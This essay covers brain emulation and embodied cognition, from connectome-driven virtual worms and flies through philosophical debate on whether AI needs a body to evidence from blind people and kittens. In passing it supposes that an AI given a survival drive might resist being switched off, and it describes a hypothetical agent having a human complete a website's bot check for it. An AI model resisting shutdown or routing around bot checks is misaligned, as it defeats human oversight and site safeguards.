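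Others reply that memories and personality depend on the brain's lasting structure, while hunger or a surge of hormones soon passes. People do remain themselves through illness and missed meals, but a lasting change can matter more. An underactive thyroid, for example, can leave someone tired and depressed for years. The comparison with lost limbs doesn't settle the question, because amputees keep their hormones and blood supply. Even a severe spinal injury leaves intact the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Nobody has ever lived without a body's chemistry, so there is no direct evidence of how much of it a person could do without.

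Meeting this need would take a chemical model of the body rather than a mechanical one. It would have to track the concentrations of substances that reach the brain and how they respond to eating, exertion and stress, but it would not have to simulate a working liver. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of small molecules in the human body at 2,000 to 2,500 and note that most of their levels change no faster than once per second, so the model would need little computation. Interactions between proteins may also matter, and there are about 650,000 of them. It would be harder to find out what each substance does to neurons, and the same gap in knowledge makes neuromodulation difficult to model.

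### A worm in a closed loop

The only brain models that researchers have joined to a body are models of animal brains. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such work, describes behaviour as the product of nested feedback loops. A movement changes what the animal feels from its own body in one loop, and what it sees, smells or touches in a wider one.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed virtual worm, but in its simulation signals went from the neurons to the body and not back again. BAAIWorm, which a team led by Lei Ma at Peking University published in 2024, closes the loop. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes how it works:

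1. The virtual worm senses the concentration of food around it.
2. That signal changes the activity of the simulated neurons.
3. The neurons contract some of the body's 96 muscles.
4. The body pushes against a simulated fluid and moves, which changes the concentration it senses.

The neurons are compartment models with 14 types of ion channel, and the team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. The center says the network includes all 302 of the worm's neurons, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues count 136. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. When the team removed the synapses and gap junctions, or the neurons' branches, the worm moved forward less well, so the network contributed to its movement.

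The model only roughly matches real neural activity. The team compared how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated in the model and in recordings, and found a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team had also adjusted the connection strengths to reproduce these recordings, so the comparison is not an independent test. BAAIWorm shows that a detailed nervous system and a body can run together in a loop, but for only one behaviour.

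### Eon's fly: what the connectome did

Fly researchers have two open-source virtual bodies. NeuroMechFly, which Eon Systems used, has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The other, from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, can walk and fly. Each runs in a physics simulator that calculates forces and contacts. Realistic movement in these bodies usually comes from artificial neural networks trained to control them, not from a model of the fly's own neurons.

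In March 2026 Eon, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a virtual fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals from the virtual world to sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model and calculates the brain's response. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and converts it into simple commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers work out how to move the legs.

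| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Links from taste and touch to feeding and grooming | Connectome, through Shiu's model |
| Vision | Lappalainen's connectome-based model, with little effect on behaviour |
| How strongly sugar or dust excites the sensory neurons | Chosen by hand |
| How brain activity sets speed and turning | Chosen by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

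Eon Systems compares this with predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that little of the walking came from the fly's wiring. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the demonstration used only a handful. The brain model could influence when the fly turned, groomed or ate, and Shiu and colleagues had already shown the feeding and grooming responses without a body.

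The company is much more cautious in its technical account than in its announcement. It says the results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce the fly's full range of behaviour, and that the simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". In the same article, Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, argued that a random network connected to the same body in the same way might also produce a walking fly.

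### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx* (2026), which gives a concrete example of Turaga's worry. They used a worm's connectome to control a fly's body.

The virtual fly had 42 actuators that turned its leg joints and 148 sensors that measured the position and movement of its legs and body. Brunton's team fed the sensor signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. The signals then spread through the 302 neurons of the worm's connectome. The team set the connection strengths in the connectome from synapse counts and never trained them. An artificial neural network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints.

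The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely. They rewarded the decoder for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. After training, the virtual fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between its legs.

This is why lifelike behaviour does not prove that a copy is faithful:

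1. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain a fly's way of walking.
2. The combined model nevertheless walks like a fly.
3. The fly-like movement must therefore come mainly from the decoder and the recordings used to train it.
4. The same training could make a model with a fly's wiring walk too, whether that wiring was accurate or full of mistakes.
5. Somebody who saw only the walking could not tell these models apart, so the walking is not evidence that the wiring is right.

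In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the sphinx matches a fly's output but follows a different internal rule. Brunton's team suggests that the worm's connectome acts as a reservoir, a fixed network whose activity is varied enough for a trained decoder to produce useful output from it. If so, a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

The team did not test that, which is the most important criticism from the three scientists who reviewed *The digital sphinx* for the journal *eLife*. One asked for the obvious comparisons with a random network and a shuffled worm connectome. Another noted that the team had barely examined whether the result holds when the wiring or the parameters change.

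Two reviewers also doubted that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. A worm crawls by bending its body in a regular rhythm, and a fly's walking is rhythmic too, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. The model would then be less meaningless than Brunton's team says. Using a worm's connectome to steer a fly by sight might also be much harder than using it to make the fly walk. Another objection is that the team knew in advance that its model was wrong. The experiment does not show how to tell from a trained model that a simulated fly has an inaccurate fly brain.

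These are good reasons to question what the worm's wiring contributed. The main conclusion still holds, because even if that wiring supplied the rhythm, something other than a fly's brain produced realistic fly walking. One reviewer wanted the warning to cover any model with many adjustable numbers, however its builders fit them.

The sphinx is also a problem for the "embodied Turing test", which Zanichelli and colleagues describe and which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed in 2023. A virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a real animal's, whatever goes on inside. It would have to learn and to handle new surroundings and threats, which is far harder than walking along a recorded path. This would be a good test of competence, but to show that a model is an emulation, researchers would also have to look inside it, for example by silencing the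 same neuron in the model and in a living fly and comparing the effects.

Shuffling the connections is a simpler check. Shiu's model passed it for feeding, and the model had no trained decoder that could have compensated for wrong wiring. The check would also be useful for *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's connectome into the controller itself. There it would measure how much better the real wiring performs than shuffled wiring after the same training.

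### How much control lies outside the brain

Eon's trained controllers stood in for the fly's ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, which lies between the brain and the muscles. According to *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, a study of the cord in male flies, its circuits must decode commands from the brain, adjust them in response to the body's sensors, control individual muscles, and coordinate body parts to within milliseconds. Shiu's connectome covers only the brain, so a model built from it lacks these circuits.

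*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a single female fly. The cord has about 20,000 neurons, and about 1,300 descending neurons and 1,800 ascending neurons connect it to the brain. Correcting errors in the software's tracing took 155 people about three and a half years.

The researchers then estimated how strongly any neuron could influence any other. They injected a steady simulated signal into one neuron and let it spread. Each later neuron's activity is the sum of its inputs, weighted by the share of its synapses that each input provides. The influence score is the target neuron's final activity on a logarithmic scale.

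For most of the fly's body parts, sensors in the part had the strongest influence on the neurons that control it. The neurons that move the throat, for example, respond most to sensors in the throat. Swallowing changes what those sensors detect, so the neurons and sensors form a feedback loop. Longer connections coordinate these local loops and might allow a full crop, where the fly stores food, to limit further swallowing. Brain regions involved in learning and navigation have weaker connections to the loops and seem to supervise them. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, one of the project's leaders, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that "most actions are probably driven by these local loops".

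A fly brain simulated without a body would lack the leg signals that, in one proposed circuit, stop the fly from stretching out its legs any further once it has landed. When a surface looms in front of a flying fly, a descending neuron makes it stretch out its legs to land. An ascending neuron with input from leg sensors connects back to that neuron and probably inhibits it, which would stop the stretching once the feet touch down.

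The map also connects movement with body chemistry. One descending neuron has synapses on the neurons that power the wings and on brain cells that release corazonin, a hormone that frees stored energy. The same cell can therefore increase the effort of flying and help supply the fuel for it. A model that simulated the wings but not the hormone would leave out part of what this neuron does.

All of this is inferred from anatomy. The scores ignore whether a connection excites or inhibits, and the researchers say the scores are no substitute for experiments. So far the project has identified the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses. Randi's team found that the worm's wiring was a poor predictor of how signals spread, and some of the fly's apparent loops may also turn out to be weak. People may also depend less on local control than flies do, because a fly has one neuron in its nerve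 cord for every seven in its brain, a far larger share than in humans. However, a small number of neurons can still control a lot of movement.

### Why the September 2026 flies were not uploads

In the online demonstration videos of September 2026, virtual flies played *Doom*, traded cryptocurrency and hit targets in the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. The connectome behind these demonstrations came from Janelia, with computing support from Google, and covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Mineault calls the inclusion of the cord a potential game changer, because researchers can now follow simulated signals to the neurons that drive the muscles.

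An uploaded fly would have to see the game, process what it sees through its own wiring and respond with its own motor neurons. The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said the system was overtrained on one music track and failed on others. It made little use of what the fly would see, so it had mostly learned a fixed sequence of movements. Other projects also relied on training, as Brunton's team did with the worm, so a good score does not show that a fly's brain was playing.

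The wiring also came from a fly with no experience of video games. Mineault considers running a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem. *The cyborg fly* (November 2026), which uses both the male and the female maps, reports partial success: reflexes survive when engineered actuators replace the fly's muscles, but coordination still "needs stand-ins".

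## Why do some researchers hold that thought needs a body?

Unlike a scanned brain, AI built from scratch has no past experience of living in a body, so people disagree about whether it could learn to think without sensing and acting. Embodied cognition is the view that the body is part of how a mind works, not just something the mind controls.

Its supporters make claims of very different strength. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, separates weak versions, which concern some thoughts, from strong versions, which concern all thoughts. For machines, the main claims run from weak to strong roughly as follows:

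- Having a body shapes the concepts that people use.
- Only something that has seen or moved can fully grasp certain concepts, such as red or walking.
- General intelligence requires acting and observing the results, though a software environment may be enough.
- General intelligence requires a body with physical limits, either in the world or in a realistic simulation.
- General intelligence requires a living body.

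Many arguments for embodiment present good evidence for a weak claim, such as that bodies shape human concepts, but then conclude that thought needs a body. Someone can accept the weak claim and still expect a machine without a body to do an adult's cognitive work.

### Skills that nobody can write down

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day, in which programmers tried to produce intelligence by writing down facts and rules, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus thought human skill does not work this way. A learner driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor named, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and usually can't state a rule.

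Dreyfus argued that more complicated rules alone can't explain the driver's skill, because a rule doesn't specify how to apply it. A driver told to "slow down if the road is dangerous" would need more rules about what counts as dangerous, and those would need further rules in turn. He thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and long practice, which make the relevant features of a situation stand out to them.

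Dreyfus was largely right about handwritten rules, but training gives a network skills that nobody has written down. In the book's 1992 edition, he discussed neural networks and changed his objection. He now argued that a network would generalise from its experience as people do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. That is plausible for a human-like mind, but a machine could group things differently from people and still do a job competently.

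Rodney Brooks, then building robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Most robots of the time built an internal map, planned a route on it and moved. Brooks's robots instead had several simple layers of control running at once. The lowest layer stopped the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another steered it towards distant places. One robot from his laboratory collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Brooks concluded that a robot does better to keep checking the world than to store a description of it.

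Brooks also argued from evolution. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago, humans about 2.5 million years ago and writing only about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple to add afterwards. His robots were good evidence that a machine can behave usefully without a map. But the cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same year that many human tasks, such as planning next month's journey, depend on things a person cannot currently sense, so reacting to one's surroundings isn't enough.

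In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec noted that computers can match adults at draughts or intelligence tests much more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, suggests that AI does not need a body to reason, although people often cite it as evidence that AI needs one. If a machine can reason well while perceiving badly, then good reasoning does not depend on good perception. The paradox is also a reason to expect machines to do an adult's office work before they can clear a table.

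### Words defined only by other words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more characters. A program that only rearranges symbols is in the same position, and its output has meaning only for the people who read it. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad's description of such meaning as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

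Harnad thought the problem had a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out. It works roughly like this:

1. The senses produce an "iconic" representation, an analogue copy of what reaches them, such as the shape of a horse.
2. The system learns which features all horses share. This "categorical" representation allows it to recognise a horse it has never seen.
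3. It attaches the word "horse" to that category.
4. Once it has enough basic words, it can learn others by combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

Only the basic words need a direct link to the senses. In 2016, Harnad and colleagues analysed dictionaries and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the rest.

John Searle would not have accepted this solution. He considered adding cameras and microphones to the Chinese room and thought they would supply "just more Chinese", in the words of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025). A camera turns light into numbers, and the man in the room would process these by rules, as he processes the Chinese characters. If Searle is right, a robot body does not produce understanding either. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière,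 2023), Searle also meant his criticism to cover neural networks, whereas Harnad criticized only symbolic programs and hoped that neural networks could connect symbols to what they refer to.

Harnad's problem, like Searle's argument, sets no limit on what a machine can do, but the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed one in 2020. Chalmers reports that they predicted a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it cannot connect its words to the world. Tests can support or undermine that prediction, though they would not settle whether the machine's words mean anything to it.

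### Concepts built from experience

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson pointed out that people often describe abstract things in bodily terms. People say that prices rise, a friend is warm or an exam lies ahead. Lakoff and Johnson thought that these metaphors shape reasoning as well as speech. A child sees the level rise whenever someone pours more water into a glass, and later understands "more" as "up". Bakshi uses their work as anthropological support for the idea that intelligence needs grounding.

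In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that a person who thinks about a chair partly re-enacts the brain states that came with seeing chairs and sitting in them. He was arguing against the theory that the brain translates perception into an abstract code. He objected that nobody had given a good account of how the translation would happen. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) lists this objection, the "transduction problem", beside Harnad's.

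Chalmers thinks the later evidence supports a compromise, since people seem to use both sensory and abstract representations. For subjects like mathematics, the evidence strongly favours abstract ones. Even Barsalou allowed that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory content. Lakoff and Johnson's examples show how people acquired a concept, which doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring it.

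*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, argues that cognition is an activity through which an organism and its surroundings shape each other, rather than the construction of an inner picture of an already existing world. Colour is one of its main examples. Most people have three types of colour receptor, pigeons have more, and bees respond to ultraviolet light. The book concludes that there is no single set of colours that every animal is trying to represent, because the colours an animal sees depend partly on its body and way of life.

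This argument is persuasive for colour but hard to extend to all thought. Bees and people see different colours in the same flower, but having a bee's eyes would not change which numbers a mathematician found to be prime.

### Where goals come from

A machine also needs some reason to do one thing rather than another. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people get such reasons from the body. He had studied patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in their own lives. One spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment, then readily accepted the date Damasio suggested.

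Damasio proposed that experience normally links an option to a bodily feeling, such as a tightening stomach. The feeling marks the option as good or bad before the person has thought it through, so most options never need careful comparison. In his view, his patients had lost these "somatic markers". He later traced feelings back to the regulation that keeps the body alive, as Anil Seth does.

The patients are good evidence that the kind of intelligence that tests measure isn't enough to manage a life. They are weaker evidence that whatever else is needed must come from a body, because they all had working bodies and the damage was in their brains. Damasio thought the brain could sometimes bypass the body and produce the feeling through an internal "as-if" loop. A machine might therefore need a way to rank its options quickly without needing a body.

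### Recent arguments for embodied AI

Since language models became capable, defenders of embodiment have argued mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine with the breadth of human ability. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that AGI requires embodiment. They also argue that any convincing demonstration of AGI requires it, because no objective test exists and a system that has never succeeded in the real world will not persuade people. This second claim is partly a prediction about how people will react. It is weakest for work that others can check. For example, computer scientists can verify an algorithm for 3-SAT whether or not its author has a body.

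Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, give fuller reasons, three of which bear on what intelligence requires. First, they think language models state plausible falsehoods because they have no stake in being right, and that an agent that had to keep itself going would learn the value of truth. But developers can reward accuracy without giving a machine a drive to survive, and a machine with that drive might resist being switched off.

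A better argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent that acts can choose what to look at next, while a language model receives a fixed collection of text, mostly in shuffled order. Paolo and his co-authors cite a 1963 experiment in which a kitten that moved itself around developed normal vision, but one that was carried along did not.

Their best argument is that a body lets a thinker learn what causes what by acting on the world. Someone who only watches will notice that a barometer's needle falls before a storm, and might conclude that the needle causes the storm. Pushing the needle down and waiting shows that it doesn't. A thinker can also learn this from written records of other people's experiments, but only if someone has already tested the question.

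In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They observe that humans and other animals are the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, and that all of them have bodies. They also see evolutionary continuity between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and that of people.

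The observation is true but, like Seth's evidence about consciousness, it can't show which of the animals' shared features matters. The conclusion also follows partly from how Fellous and colleagues suggest defining intelligence, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. No language model could meet that definition, however well it reasoned.

They add that embodiment may be how AI gets from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. In a personal statement in the same report, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan draws a clearer distinction between two meanings of AGI. In the 2000s, he writes, it meant a machine that could learn and adapt as broadly as a person. By the 2020s it meant a system that could do most economically valuable work. Kanan thinks that human-like AI needs continual learning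 and some form of embodiment, and that language models will not lead to it. But he expects systems without those features to do a great deal of economically valuable work.

### LeCun and models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a claim about competence. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing "world models" that predict how an action will change the physical world. A system can use these predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one. AMI's design, a "joint-embedding predictive architecture", predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel.

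LeCun still held this view in October 2026. At an event in Seoul, he acknowledged that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams. But he said that robots struggle with household tasks a ten-year-old can do without training, and that language models lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

He supports this with a comparison of data, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, describes. A token is a word or part of a word:

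- public text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100;
- a four-year-old's vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes.

By age four, a child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

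The arithmetic is right, but it does not establish the conclusion, because bytes measure the amount of data and not how much one can learn from it. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what the child saw a moment earlier, while people write text to record what is worth knowing. People born blind also become intelligent without any of those 115 terabytes. The comparison better supports the claim that text leaves out a lot of information about the physical world, which a machine could get in other ways.

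In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a system that learns by observing and by acting, and uses signals it generates internally to switch between the two. Cameras could supply the observations, and a robot or a simulated world could supply the consequences of acting. LeCun's position is therefore much closer to the view that intelligence needs a closed loop of action and feedback than to the view that it needs a living body.

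### Could anything think without ever having sensed?

Chalmers examines the most general form of the strong claim, the "sense-thought thesis" that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. Critics of language models often combine this thesis with the premise that these models have no senses, and conclude that the models can't think. Chalmers tries to refute the thesis by describing a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images.

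The idea resembles a thought experiment by Avicenna, an eleventh-century Persian philosopher. Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed and floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, so that he perceives nothing. The man would still know that he exists. He isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system without any inputs, and argues as follows:

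1. We can coherently imagine such a system judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes.
2. What we can coherently imagine is possible, unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.
3. The likely reasons would be that all concepts are partly sensory, or that all thinking involves the body, movement or a connection to the environment.
4. The evidence supports these claims about some thinking but not about all of it.
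5. A pure thinker is therefore possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

Chalmers accepts that such a mind would have limits. It could think about itself, logic, causes and abstract scientific theories. But it could not fully grasp redness or what it is like to walk, and it would know space only as mathematics. Language would help a great deal. A system that reads about Barack Obama can think about him because the name reaches it through a chain of people that began with somebody who met him. Most people know about historical figures this way.

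Step 2 is the most debatable, because we can imagine things that turn out to be impossible. Before chemists discovered what water is made of, people could imagine water without hydrogen. Chalmers admits that thinking might have a hidden nature of this kind, and that a later discovery could tie it to the senses. He answers that a machine that did everything else thinking involves would still be on a par with a thinker, which is enough if the question is about competence.

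A more serious limitation is that Chalmers's thinker starts with its concepts already in place. Chalmers thinks a human born without any senses would very likely never become able to think. Paolo and LeCun are mainly concerned with how a machine could acquire its knowledge, so the possibility of a ready-made pure thinker does not address their concern.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, do discuss learning. They define embodiment as presence in physical space. Grounding, in their sense, gives symbols consistent meanings by tying them to things outside the symbols, and those things may be digital. They then define intelligence by four properties and argue that an agent can have each one without a body:

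- Motivation means preferring some states of the world to others. The preferences must come from outside the symbols, but human feedback can supply them. Ma and Narayanan answer Damasio that staying alive is just one very long and difficult goal, and that a sufficiently difficult goal in a rich digital environment could play the same role.
- Prediction needs neither a body nor grounding, since language models learned to predict text from text alone.
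- Understanding causes requires an agent to act and see what changes. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it need not be physical.
- Learning from experience requires a way to score results and a way to improve the score. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error, without touching a board.

If these four properties are enough for intelligence, a body is not necessary. Ma and Narayanan also infer that grounding is necessary, because every property except prediction depends on it.

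They illustrate the argument with an imaginary language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A cooperative human gives it the goal of earning a set amount of money by a deadline. The model looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code or processing data, compares what each kind of work earns, and does more of whatever pays best. The human will move money or complete a website's bot check, but only on the model's instructions.

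Much of this debate depends on the definition of intelligence, as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. They checked their four properties against five published definitions, but two require an agent to deal effectively with "the environment" or "his environment". A software agent meets that condition only if a digital environment counts. The same agent would fail Fellous and colleagues' definition, which mentions survival and reproduction.

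Ma and Narayanan also require less for "grounding" than Harnad did. He wanted a word like "horse" to connect to horses through the senses, while they accept any consistent connection to something outside the symbols. Their definition is reasonable for software, where "file" refers to something the agent can open, change and delete. But it doesn't show how the agent would connect "horse" to a horse, except through what people have written, photographed or told it.

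Part of the dispute is only about the word "body":

| | What counts as embodied | Would the internet agent count? |
|---|---|---|
| Paolo and colleagues | Anything that senses, affects, learns from and adapts to its environment, including a network router | Yes, if it keeps learning |
| Fellous and colleagues | A physical, biological or simulated system with sensors, actuators and a lasting identity, generally with a body subject to physics | Doubtful |
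| Ma and Narayanan | Something present in physical space | No |

Paolo and Ma disagree about whether intelligence needs embodiment, but both would accept a software agent that acts, observes the results and learns from them.

### Does software give enough feedback?

For some work, a software environment gives better feedback than the physical world. A program either passes its tests or fails, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and an agent can easily try thousands of times. LeCun said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are two of the fields where a computer can check results most easily, so his exceptions support Ma and Narayanan's view that a closed loop can work without a body.

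In other work, the feedback comes from outside the computer. An agent can design a drug or a chair on a server, but someone has to test the drug on cells or sit in the chair. In Ma and Narayanan's own example, a human helper does whatever the agent can't. This shows that an agent might manage without a body of its own if it can rely on a human's. Many human jobs are similar. Architects rarely lay bricks, for example, though they have at least handled solid objects.

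Ma and Narayanan consider the objection that digital signals carry too little information. They reply that, by a theorem from signal processing, samples can capture a continuous signal exactly if they are taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Music on a compact disc, for example, has 44,100 samples per second, enough for frequencies up to about 22,000 cycles per second, slightly above the limit of human hearing.

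The theorem shows that a recording can hold everything a sense organ picks up, but a recording does not respond to what the agent does. A video of someone folding a shirt does not show what would have happened if they had pulled harder. To learn that, an agent needs a real shirt or a simulator that accurately calculates how cloth stretches and slips.

Their other reply is that an agent can be intelligent without any physical intuition. This may be true of intelligence in general, but human-level intelligence needs physical intuition, because an adult's cognitive work includes thinking about physical things. For example, a nurse on an emergency phone line never touches the patient but has to work out how a caller can safely move an injured person.

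Ma and Narayanan argue that a machine could in principle learn such things from images and sound, and they cite networks that learned about gravity from visual data alone. They concede that this is extremely inefficient, and that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" to acquire physical intuition. They also expect AI to become intelligent first through embodiment, because building a sufficiently rich and consistent digital world would be so hard. In practice, their view is close to LeCun's, since a machine may learn about shirts and injured people far more efficiently by handling things, even if it could in principle learn another way.

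## What do people and AI models that lack senses or movement show?

If a thinker can understand only what it has sensed or done, people who lack a sense or a limb should have gaps in their understanding, and so should language models. Researchers have found some gaps, but they are smaller than the strong claims about embodiment predict. All the people studied had bodies, though, and all the models learned from text by people with bodies, so none of the experiments shows what a mind could do if nobody had ever sensed anything.

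### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In the 1963 kitten experiment that Paolo and his co-authors cite, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether seeing is enough for normal vision or whether an animal must also move itself. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness attached to one end of a beam. The other sat in a gondola at the opposite end, so every step its partner took moved it the same amount. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go past, but only the walking kitten controlled the movement.

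The kittens that had walked learned to stretch out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface. Held and Hein also tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep drop under the other. The walking kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the riding kittens chose the two sides about equally often. Hein later reported that kittens could not learn to reach for things by sight until they had learned to walk by sight.

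This is good evidence that a closed loop helps an animal learn to guide its movements by sight. But Held and Hein did not test anything like reasoning, and the riding kittens passed the same tests after only two days of moving freely in a lit room. Another possible explanation for the result is that the riding kittens had nothing worth paying attention to. In the 1980s, the psychologist Richard Walk and his colleagues found that kittens that could not walk around, but watched toy cars racing on a track, learned to judge depth about as well as kittens that walked.

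### What blind people know about appearance

The English philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could teach a blind person what colour is. He thought someone blind from birth might learn to call marigolds yellow but believe that "yellow" meant their texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Each person received cards with the names of 30 animals, in braille or print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers counted how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, and then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs of animals identically:

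- shape: 0.81;
- skin texture: 0.77;
- colour: 0.35.

The blind and sighted groups agreed on many things that most of the blind participants could never have checked by touch. For example, 15 of the 20 blind people and 19 of the 20 sighted people judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. The groups disagreed more about details. Only the sighted group consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows, and 30% of the blind participants said elephants have fur.

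The result for colour is surprising, because colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants described the colour of a pile in a word or two, but their descriptions of shape were long and inconsistent. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. A pigeon is a bird, so it has feathers, but a polar bear's colour doesn't follow from its being a bear. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

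Another possibility is that sighted people's speech contains too little information about animal colours. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that it doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours.

Blind people can reason well about colour. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) describes an experiment in which people blind from birth understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Yet only about half of the blind participants in this line of research called bananas yellow. They knew less about the colours of particular things than about how colour works, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke expected.

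Brain scans suggest that sighted people store knowledge of objects' colours in two ways, only one of which depends on having seen the colours. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang and colleagues compared this knowledge in blind and sighted people. Some brain regions supported it only in sighted people, but a region towards the front of the left temporal lobe supported it in both groups.

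These studies show that a person can have rich concepts of visible things without sight. They do not show that a person could manage without any senses, because blind people can learn a great deal through touch and hearing. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people were as likely as sighted people to gesture for objects that people handle, but less likely to do so for animals and for objects that people do not handle. Blindness also changes the brain itself, as well as the input it receives. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, which may help them understand complicated sentences.

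### Recognising movements one has never made

In the 1990s, researchers found that monkeys have "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else perform it. This led to the theory that people recognise an action by silently imitating it. If so, someone who has never had arms should find it hard to recognise what other people do with theirs.

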